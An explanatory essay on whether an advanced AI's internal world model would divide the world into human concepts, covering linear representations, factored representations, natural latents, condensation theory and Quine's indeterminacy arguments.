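# Whether an advanced AI's world model would divide the world into human concepts, and how to test it

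## What it means for a world model to be made of concepts

A world model is the internal structure that a system uses to represent and predict its environment. People use one when they hear a glass fall in the next room and expect shards on the floor. AI systems that learn to predict text, images or the results of actions also develop internal structures that track the world their data comes from. Researchers do not yet know whether those structures divide the world as people do, into things like trees, temperatures and harms. It is easier to check what a system is planning, or to stop it from harming people, if something inside the system corresponds to "people" and to "harm".

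### From input to activations

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the results, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, but nobody specifies what the activations should mean. If a layer produces 4,000 numbers, its activations for each input can be treated as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, so researchers describe them in geometric terms.

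*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates its definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The living room is the world W. A camera α turns it into an input, the first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the rest turns the activations into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, for instance a weighted sum, recovers from the activations a simplified picture of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In symbols, g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W), where φ(W) is that position.

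The function g must be simple, because a complicated enough g could compute the floor plan by itself. Li and colleagues add further conditions for the same reason. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the floor plan off the camera image, and as emergent only if none can read it off the output. It counts as causal if it controls some aspect of what the network does. Their example of a causal model is a single neuron in a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation tracked the reviewer's mood, and the network wrote negative text when researchers fixed the activation at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. A lookup table that predicts every tic-tac-toe position perfectly has no world model in this sense.

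### Directions, subspaces and regions

A concept is a reusable part of a representation that stands for one thing, property or category and can combine with other concepts. In a space of activations, the simplest candidate for such a part is a direction. Some early language models represented words as points, and the step from "king" to "queen" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "man" to "woman". That direction stands for gender and combines with whatever else the word means.

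The claim that networks in general work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding another feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are. The word arithmetic is also less reliable than its fame suggests. One set of word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

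A direction that activates for a concept might represent something that merely correlates with it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The direction responded to the bridge in many languages and in pictures. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which rules out "bridges" or "landmarks" as its meaning. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, whereas forcing a mere correlate would not have changed the output.

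Some concepts, such as the days of the week, have too many values to fit easily along one direction. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, so the concept occupies a plane, a two-dimensional subspace of the activation space. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the positions between the days represent anything. They pushed activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the circle held seven separate states, each a region of the plane. Clock time, the natural candidate for what lies between Monday and Tuesday, varied mainly along an axis at 88 degrees to the plane.

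*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses regions as its basic unit, describing each activation by the region it falls in and its offset from that region's centre along ten local directions. One region in Llama covers films, and its local directions separate genres. Another centres on the word "National", and its local directions track how the word is used.

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) does not presuppose any of these shapes. It defines a concept's representation as whatever geometric object captures the concept's boundaries and the variation inside them. Ideally the object is complete (it contains everything relevant to the concept) and exclusive (it contains nothing else). The paper compares ten ways of finding such objects for concepts like animals and countries. Flat subspaces offset from the origin steered the models' text more reliably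 than single directions did, and most of the advantage came from the offset, so a concept's position seems to matter as well as its direction. None of the methods consistently beat a plain request in the prompt.

### A world with two properties

A model could contain any of these shapes and still lack separate parts. We can define a part exactly using a toy world that holds one object at a time. The object is either a cube or a sphere and either red or blue, and its shape and colour vary independently. Here are three ways to store the four possibilities as numbers.

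| Object | Aligned | Rotated | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blue cube | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Red sphere | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue sphere | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The aligned representation gives each property its own axis, with shape as the first number and colour as the second. The rotated representation is the same square of points turned by 45 degrees. The listed representation has one slot for each combination of shape and colour, with a 1 in the slot for the object that is present.

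All three representations carry the same information, and in each the colour can be found with a simple rule. Even in the listed representation, adding the second and fourth numbers gives 1 for blue and 0 for red. The representations differ when one tries to change only the colour.

In the aligned representation, adding (0, 1) turns any red object blue. The same step would work for a pyramid at (2, 0) that had never appeared in blue. In the rotated representation, adding (−0.71, 0.71) turns both red shapes blue, but no single number represents colour. Lowering only the red cube's first number by 0.71 moves it halfway to blue and also half a step off the scale of shapes. Someone who inspected the numbers one at a time would therefore miss the parts, which a search for directions would find.

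In the listed representation, the step from red cube to blue cube is (−1, 1, 0, 0), and the step from red sphere to blue sphere is (0, 0, −1, 1). These steps are at right angles to each other. Adding the cube's step to the red sphere gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), which represents no object. A rule that swaps slots could recolour every object, but it would need a separate clause for each shape, and each new shape would require new slots and another clause.

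A factored representation splits into parts, one for each factor of the world, that can vary and be used separately. The aligned and rotated representations are factored, and the listed one is not. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) give a general definition in which a representation is disentangled, their word for factored, if it divides into independent subspaces and each kind of change in the world affects only one of them. They do not require any particular choice of axes. Other researchers have wanted one property per axis, a standard the rotated representation fails. The two groups disagree about which representations should count as the same, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) uses this question to distinguish versions of the linear hypothesis.

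A factored representation also needs fewer dimensions than a joint one. If it takes d₁ numbers to describe the first factor's possible states as probabilities, d₂ for the second, and so on, a joint representation of all combinations varies in (d₁ × d₂ × …) − 1 dimensions, and a factored one in (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, similar to language models, on sequences from five hidden processes with three such numbers each. The joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and the factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations.

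Something close to the listed representation also occurs in practice. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined 46 vision models for changes such as "two" to "three" or "clean" to "dirty". Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, they detected a consistent direction for the change in 99.1% of tests. The direction from one kind of image detectably fitted another, such as raised fingers, in only 52.2% of tests. One model trained on labelled photographs had a "two to three" direction for digits, for fingers, for dots and for rendered spheres, but most pairs of these directions were no better aligned than chance. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a labelled concept from activations, could succeed on each kind of image without revealing this mismatch. The results varied by concept and model. The directions for "dog" to "horse"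 carried over almost everywhere, and in CLIP, a model that learns from images with captions, the "two to three" directions all aligned at least somewhat.

### The human side of the comparison

Human concepts don't form a fixed list against which to check a network. Most everyday concepts lack a strict definition. *Categories and Concepts*, a psychology textbook chapter from Noba, gives the example of a dog that has lost a leg or its bark but is still a dog. Membership also comes in degrees. People rate robins as better examples of birds than penguins, and the best explanation is that robins share more features with other birds and fewer with fish. When researchers asked people questions such as whether an olive is a fruit or a sponge is a kitchen utensil, then asked again two weeks later, people changed their answers on borderline items up to 22% of the time. This kind of concept is more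 like a region with a centre and a blurred edge than an on-off switch.

Concepts also form hierarchies, such as brown bear, bear, mammal and animal, and people favour a middle level. In one experiment that Noba describes, people naming pictures used middle-level names 1,595 times, more specific names 14 times and a more general name once. The level people favour depends on who is speaking. North Americans tend to say "tree" and "fish" where people in less industrialised societies use words equivalent to "elm" and "trout", and birdwatchers identify a bird as a sparrow rather than just as a bird.

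People who share a language and a country still differ in their concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), about 1,800 people in the United States judged similarity. Half were asked about animals, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, and half about politicians. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. The paper estimates from the pattern of answers that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Participants were largely unaware of this variation and typically expected about two thirds of others to agree with them. These answers show that the relations among concepts, which a comparison with a network would also measure, vary a good deal from person to person. Many of the comparisons were awkward, so the result isn't evidence that people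 disagree about which birds are finches. Standard word norms average away the variation between people, as the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts points out. It also warns about psychology's reliance on Western samples.

"The human factoring" is therefore a range of ways to divide the world into concepts. A network's concept of "bird" may differ from one person's and still fall well within the range found among people, so measured comparisons of people and models have to allow for this variation.

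### Three claims that can come apart

The idea that an AI's world model would consist of human concepts combines three claims: a trained network has reusable parts, different networks have the same parts, and those parts match human concepts. Each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

In the example of the cubes and spheres, an object can be called "odd" if it is a blue cube or a red sphere. Shape and oddness together identify every object, just as shape and colour do. One network might store shape and colour, and another shape and oddness. Both would have reusable parts, and both could predict equally well. If every network settled on shape and oddness, the networks would agree with one another, but a person looking for colour would not find it among their parts. If the first number is shape (0 for cubes, 1 for spheres) and the second is oddness (1 for odd objects, 0 for the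 rest), the red objects sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the blue ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour would fail even though the network had all the information.

Higgins and colleagues anticipated this problem. There may be several ways to divide the possible changes in a world, some of which mix colour with position, and they assume that the world's structure makes one division natural. They also cite a proof that a model cannot learn to separate factors such as colour and position from unlabelled data without some bias in the model or the data.

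The board game Othello provides a real counterpart to oddness, which may seem contrived. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers probed a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent reached 99%. "Mine" combines a disc's colour with whose turn it is, just as oddness combines colour and shape. People understand "mine" well, so the network's concept was hardly alien, but the researchers still had to think of it before they could find it.

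There is also some evidence that different networks have different parts. As Shafran and colleagues divided activation space more finely, the regions in Google's Gemma-2-2B came to correspond to particular words, while those in Llama-3.1-8B mostly continued to correspond to broad themes. An automated procedure produced the labels, which cover two layers in each model, so this suggests that the models' groupings differ but doesn't reliably measure how much.

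An AI's world model could match human concepts in some areas and not in others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that neither people nor AI systems need have exactly one ontology, meaning one set of things and properties they use to model the world. The essay predicts that advanced systems will keep something like the human concept of a dog, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than the features people already use. It expects them not to keep human theoretical concepts. Physics has replaced its basic notions several times since the ancient Greeks, and a system that outdid human physicists might well replace them again.

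## The view that good models of the world arrive at human concepts

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a capable AI would divide the world in much the same way as people do. His argument starts from the observation that little of the detail in one part of the world makes a difference anywhere else. A gear contains an astronomical number of atoms, but it affects the rest of the machine almost entirely through one number, its angle of rotation. Someone predicting the machine can therefore track the angle and ignore the atoms. Wentworth's talk slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describe abstraction as summarising the information in a chunk of the world that is relevant "far away".

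### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has summaries that many kinds of mind would learn, and that human concepts are largely such summaries. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits it into three sub-claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system can fit in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

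Abstractability is about the world, so it could hold even if no neural network contained reusable parts. The case for it comes mostly from science. A physicist who wants to predict the speed of a sled needs only a few numbers, such as the slope and the friction, and can ignore the positions of individual snowflakes. Wentworth argues in his slides that something like this must be true fairly often, or science could not work as it does. That seems right for many systems, though scientists tend to choose systems that can be simplified this way.

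The argument that good models of the world arrive at human concepts draws on how children learn words. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort 100 objects into "dogs" and "not dogs". Each time an adult says whether a particular object is a dog, the child can rule out half of the remaining ways, so 2⁹⁵ are left after five answers. Five answers can settle the word's meaning only if the child has narrowed the possibilities to about 32 before hearing it.

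Wentworth and Lorell cite no studies of children, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the exact number of examples. It also doesn't explain where the shortlist comes from. The world may have so few good ways of grouping things that any learner would find them. Or evolution may have given all children similar brains, in which case children would share the shortlist with their parents, but an AI might not.

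Wentworth and Lorell cite findings about AI systems as evidence for convergence. Neural networks seem to contain a good deal of structure that people can interpret, and engineers can merge parts of separately trained networks into a working network. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the research behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that different networks are approaching a common representation. They conclude that convergence is the default, at least to a large extent.

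### Two agents with the same predictions

Evidence that concepts often converge doesn't show when they must converge. Two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one model's concepts must still be recoverable from the other's.

Their setup has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two observations, X₁ and X₂. These might be two regions of space, or one region at two times. Each agent has a probabilistic model, Mᴬ or Mᴮ, and the two models give every combination of observations the same probability:

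P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ) = P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ)

Each model also contains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used to explain the observations. Alice's latent Λᴬ may have nothing obvious in common with Bob's latent Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

Their answer uses two conditions. A latent Λ meets the mediation condition if the observations are independent for anyone who knows its value:

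P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls. A run of sixes in the first batch is a reason to expect more sixes in the second, but only because it suggests that the die is loaded. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate in this way, since the purpose of such a model is to explain why its observations are correlated.

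A latent meets the redundancy condition if each observation is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A bicycle's colour is redundant over small patches of its picture, because any one patch shows the colour. It probably doesn't mediate between the patches, because they also share other things, such as the lighting. If the observations are single rolls of the die, its bias mediates between them but isn't redundant, because one roll can't reveal it. A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions, so it explains all the dependence between the observations and can be read off from each alone.

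Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that Λ′ can be computed from either variable alone, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Λ is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both are equal to Λ′, Λ′ must be independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if it has a single value for each value of Λ.

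If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and because Bob's latent mediates, his determines hers, whatever else his contains. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in labelling, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

The second theorem is the converse, that Alice can guarantee translation only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ for translation to be guaranteed. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition. Alice's latent mediates by assumption, so it meets both conditions for being natural.

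Real cases seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy H(Λ′ | Λ) is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers that someone who knows Λ still needs, on average, to find Λ′. The redundancy error εᵣ is an upper limit on H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). The mediation error εₘ is an upper limit on the information that X₁ still carries about X₂ for someone who knows Λ. The first theorem then becomes

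H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ εₘ + 2εᵣ

so small failures of the conditions can cause only a small failure of translation.

### Temperature and coin flips

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates almost certainly agree, so temperature is approximately redundant. Because molecular motion is chaotic, once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no further information about the other, so temperature also approximately mediates between them. If the theorem applies, any model that explains the dependence between the chunks has latents from which one could calculate the temperature, even if whoever uses the model has no word for it. Wentworth and Lorell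 argue only informally that temperature meets these conditions, and they don't calculate the approximation errors.

They do compute them for a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is the mediator Λ, and it mediates exactly, so εₘ = 0. The majority side in the first batch is the redundant variable Λ′.

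The first batch determines its own majority exactly. The second batch nearly always determines it too, because a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for example, will almost certainly produce a majority of heads in both. Wentworth and Lorell sum over all 1,001 × 1,001 combinations of head counts and find that an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remains. They check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. That band contains 6% of the possible biases, and the uncertainty inside it is around one bit, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

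By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty left about the majority side. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has a full bit, so knowing the bias removes most of the uncertainty. The bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits, because only one of the two redundancy conditions has any error here and that error needs to be counted only once. The actual remaining uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

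Carol's majority is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because coins with biases of 60% and 90% have the same majority but behave quite differently. The bias itself comes closer to being one, but no finite number of flips can determine it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine from each batch but leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained. The grouping of the flips also matters, because the proven error bound grows with the number of observations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations.

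Their third example is a system that conserves one part of its state and scrambles the rest, which makes the conserved part an approximate natural latent between the system's early and late states. This example may be the closest to everyday concepts, since people also name things by what lasts.

The theorems do not imply that any particular mind will use a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect minds to use one. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel would save space by passing on only the latent. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that can't depend on any single input would benefit from tracking it.

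### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) leads to a similar conclusion by considering how much information must be looked up to answer questions. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Each guest brings questions from a known list and asks them all at once. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The system is judged only by the total amount of text the clerk fetches, and less is better.

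Minimising how much the clerk has to fetch favours shared notebooks. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained them, the clerk would have to fetch the explanation twice for a guest who asked about both subjects. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids the repetition. Ordinary compression minimises the size of the whole collection instead. It doesn't favour separate notebooks, and the clerk would typically have to unpack everything to answer one question.

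In the mathematical version, the questions are variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The simple score for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of the notebooks the clerk fetches. Eisenstat also defines a conditioned score, which counts only the information each notebook adds to the notebooks with broader tags, since the clerk always has those on the desk too. Neither score can fall below the joint entropy of the answers, which is the least information needed to convey them. A scheme whose conditioned score equals this minimum is a perfect condensation.

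Kirchner (2026) works through a small example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then cat or dog if the topic is animals, or hammer or saw if it is tools. The topic carries one bit and each word adds one more, for a total of four bits. The table gives the number of bits the clerk must read under three filing schemes.

| Question | Minimum | Each word filed whole | Topic shared by all three words | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only |
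|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The scheme that files the topic under all three words always keeps the clerk's reading to a minimum. With the other schemes, the clerk has to read the topic more than once.

Eisenstat proved that two schemes that both come close enough to the minimum have approximately matching contents. Kirchner notes that the match is cumulative. For any set of tags, if you pool the notebook that has exactly those tags with all the notebooks that have broader ones, the combined information is about the same in both schemes, even if they distribute it differently among the notebooks.

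The topic in Kirchner's example is also a natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. Any natural latent yields a condensation, with the latent in a notebook that has all the tags and the rest of each observation in a notebook of its own. Conversely, pooling all the notebooks with more than one tag gives a mediator, but reconstructing it may take all the observations except one. Wentworth and Lorell's theory leaves out the information that belongs to a single observation, whereas condensation keeps it in notebooks with one tag. The requirement on Bob is also stronger in condensation, because Eisenstat's theorem compares two schemes that both score well, while under natural latents his latent only has to mediate.

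Condensation, however, can separate a world model into parts. In the world of cubes and spheres, shape and colour carry the same information as shape and "oddness", which is true of blue cubes and red spheres. If X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the object, the natural latent is the object's whole description, and the theorems give no reason to pick out colour rather than oddness as a part of it. But suppose the questions are what two people would feel by touch and what two colour sensors would read. With one notebook for shape and one for colour, the clerk can answer any set of these questions by fetching the fewest possible bits. With notebooks for shape and oddness, the clerk must fetch both, two bits in all, to predict a sensor reading that carries only one bit, so colour scores better than oddness.

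The score favours colour only because of the questions. If the questions were about the two photographs, shape and colour would share all their tags and belong in one notebook, and the score would not indicate how to divide that notebook. This dependence on the questions fits Eisenstat's outlook. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't really reflect this, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

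### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but Wentworth and Lorell say these need not be everything the agents observe. An AI that predicts the world better than people do cannot agree with them about everything. But it could disagree with them about how a protein folds and agree about where a ball will land, and the theorem could still apply to the ball. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific revolutions. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new one explains all the interactions between them, then any natural latent over them in the old theory carries over to the new one.

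This reply works for human concepts that are natural latents, because the AI's latents determine them, but the AI may also have latents that no human concept determines.

The guarantee also places no limit on how complicated the translation may be. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, which in the gas example is a complete list of the positions and velocities of the molecules in one chunk. That list determines the temperature, but we wouldn't say that Bob had the concept of temperature. Li and colleagues ruled out such cases by requiring a simple function. The theorems have no such requirement, so an AI could satisfy them and still have no part that corresponds to temperature. Only the informal arguments about narrow channels and unreliable inputs give reason to expect such a part.

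Those arguments depend on how the AI learns. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that learning algorithms have different biases from people. Deep networks seem less likely than human perception to treat similar inputs similarly, which lets tiny changes to an image fool them. The commenter suggested that a theorem about convergence might need conditions on the training objective or the algorithm. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth has said that enough data should outweigh the learner's starting assumptions in a very wide range of cases. This is a good reason to expect similar predictions but a weaker reason to expect similar latents, because data cannot distinguish between two models that predict it equally well.

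Alice and Bob must also agree on how to split what they see into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial, and usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separate in space or time. A commenter on an earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, worried that the approach is circular because it starts with "dogs are things" and works backwards. The commenter thought thermodynamics seemed more objective, since it began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at its abstractions. Eisenstat concedes part of the point and, according to Demski, avoids the word "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Condensation starts from questions the agents share, so it explains how some shared concepts lead to others but not where the first ones come from.

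Even with an agreed split, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires some function of the first observation to always equal some function of the second, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and the observations to be otherwise independent. Suppose two sensors each show "hot" half the time and agree on 90% of readings. All four combinations of readings occur, so only a constant is exactly redundant, and a constant can't explain why the sensors tend to agree. Alice might treat the first sensor's reading as the true state and the second as a noisy copy, while Bob does the reverse. Their predictions are identical and both latents mediate between the sensors, but someone who knows Bob's latent still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, out of an original 1 bit.

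Nobody has shown how much of the world resembles the gas and how much resembles the sensors. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner formalised several of Wentworth's earlier results and criticised the programme's progress and methods. Wentworth largely accepted that some key claims lacked theoretical support. One was that strict rules linking parts of the world would in practice leave only low-dimensional summaries. Wentworth had based this claim on intuitions from physics and came to think it was arguably not true in general. The 2025 theorems are cleaner than the earlier results, but they describe only what follows when a natural latent exists, so they do not establish abstractability either.

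Condensation has a similar gap. Demski says that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. The cubes and spheres provide an example if guests can ask about shape, colour and oddness. Any two answers are independent, so they share no information, but together they determine the third. With a one-bit notebook for each answer, a guest who asks all three questions must read three bits, although two would be enough. Keeping only the shape and colour notebooks removes that excess, but a guest who asks only about oddness must then read two bits instead of one. Keeping only shape and oddness moves the excess to colour. All three schemes exceed the minimum by one bit on one set of questions, and they contain different concepts.

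Demski also finds it hard to justify the rules of the information desk except by their results. The rules ignore the amount of computation required. If a master index could direct the clerk to the right page, the most efficient scheme would store each answer separately, with no shared notebooks, unless the rules also penalized storage. Demski suspects that a better theory would trade off computation against storage.

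In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) acknowledges that the theory has few natural examples. The paper describes a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, under which a latent must be recoverable from enough of the observations that depend on it. In its worked example, the observations are sums of rolls of biased dice, and the latents are the biases. Eisenstat calls for less artificial examples, and sees reasons to think that the colours at different points in a visual scene will often fail the standard.

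For example, one latent might hold a tree's rough position and shape, and smaller ones the details of its branches. An observer who can't see the area around a branch won't know the tree's shape well, so recovering the tree requires observing that area. But for the tree to be a separate concept, it must be recoverable without the details of the branch. Both conditions can hold if the tree is much larger than the branch, but many scenes contain things of every size in between.

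Eisenstat hopes that weaker forms of agreement will survive in such cases. One candidate is a random walk, such as a point that moves one step left or right at each tick. Two agents might summarise the walk by recording the point's position at different sets of times. Their latents won't match one to one, but a few of one agent's latents will nearly determine each of the other's. A single human concept might likewise correspond to several of an AI's.

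Kirchner tested the score on real text, using the words at different positions as the questions. One method was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of items from a learned dictionary. On eight-word openings of children's stories, it found features in the language model GPT-2 small that several positions shared. The leading feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". On random stretches of web text, no method changed the score by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this to word positions being the wrong questions for such text, which may well contain other kinds of shared concepts. If so, even a correct theory of condensation would not reveal shared concepts until someone chose suitable questions. Kirchner did not test the claim that matters most for convergence, that two schemes with good scores agree.

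Human-compatibility remains an empirical claim, since the theorems would hold for agents of any kind. Wentworth and Lorell say that speakers could in principle guarantee translation by choosing words for natural latents, but would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. Concepts also depend on experience, so people who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, though Wentworth says they would recognise it as a thing as soon as they met it. Wentworth is much less confident about human values. The things people care about may be natural abstractions, but Wentworth doubts that values are, because they differ so widely between cultures.

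## The view that human concepts reflect human needs, senses and data

An AI might predict the world as well as people do, or better, with concepts that no person has. On this view, human concepts depend on what people want, what their senses detect and what they have chosen to record, so a system with other aims, sensors or data would divide the world differently. The theorems about natural latents do not rule this out, because they apply only where a natural latent exists.

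### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In Quine's best-known argument, a linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing at other animals and noting whether the speaker agrees. A second linguist guesses "undetached rabbit part". An undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is, so every answer that supports the first guess supports the second equally well (*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Quine thought there was no fact about which linguist was right, not merely too little evidence to tell.

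He generalised the point with proxy functions, which match every physical object with a stand-in, such as all of space and time apart from that object. He then reinterpreted each predicate so that it is true of the stand-in exactly when the old predicate was true of the original. "The rabbit is white" is now about the rest of the universe, but it is true in the same circumstances as before because the two changes cancel out. All predictions also stay the same.

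Proxy functions threaten the idea of shared concepts less than they seem to, because anyone who has the function can translate every statement back. Two models that predict equally well but can't be translated into each other would be more worrying, but Quine never claimed to have shown that such pairs exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he called it an open question whether a complete theory of the world could have a rival of this kind. Greimann (2021) rejects even the milder conclusion that several interpretations of our terms are equally correct, arguing that proxy functions show only that the terms are ambiguous.

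Researchers can look inside a network, whereas Quine's linguists could only observe behaviour, but this extra evidence doesn't settle what an internal state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state activates for dogs and also for horses in poor light. It might represent "dog" and sometimes activate in error, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and be correct each time. A record of when the state activates fits both readings. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the system uses the state. If later layers use it to predict barking, for instance, "dog" is the better reading.

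### Why data alone cannot pick out the factors

Quine's argument shows that other concepts are possible. In machine learning, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a learner cannot recover the independent factors behind unlabelled data unless it makes further assumptions.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a computer draws pictures of grey discs, choosing a size z₁ and a brightness z₂ independently for each picture. Both numbers follow the same bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the probability density of a pair is

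p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

The density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is perfectly round. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the density has the same formula in u₁ and u₂, so they are independent Gaussians too. u₁ runs from small and bright to large and dim, and u₂ from small and dim to large and bright. A learner could treat these as the basic properties of discs and recover the size as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 whenever it had to predict a picture. Both descriptions give every picture the same probability, so even an unlimited number of pictures would provide no evidence for one over the other.

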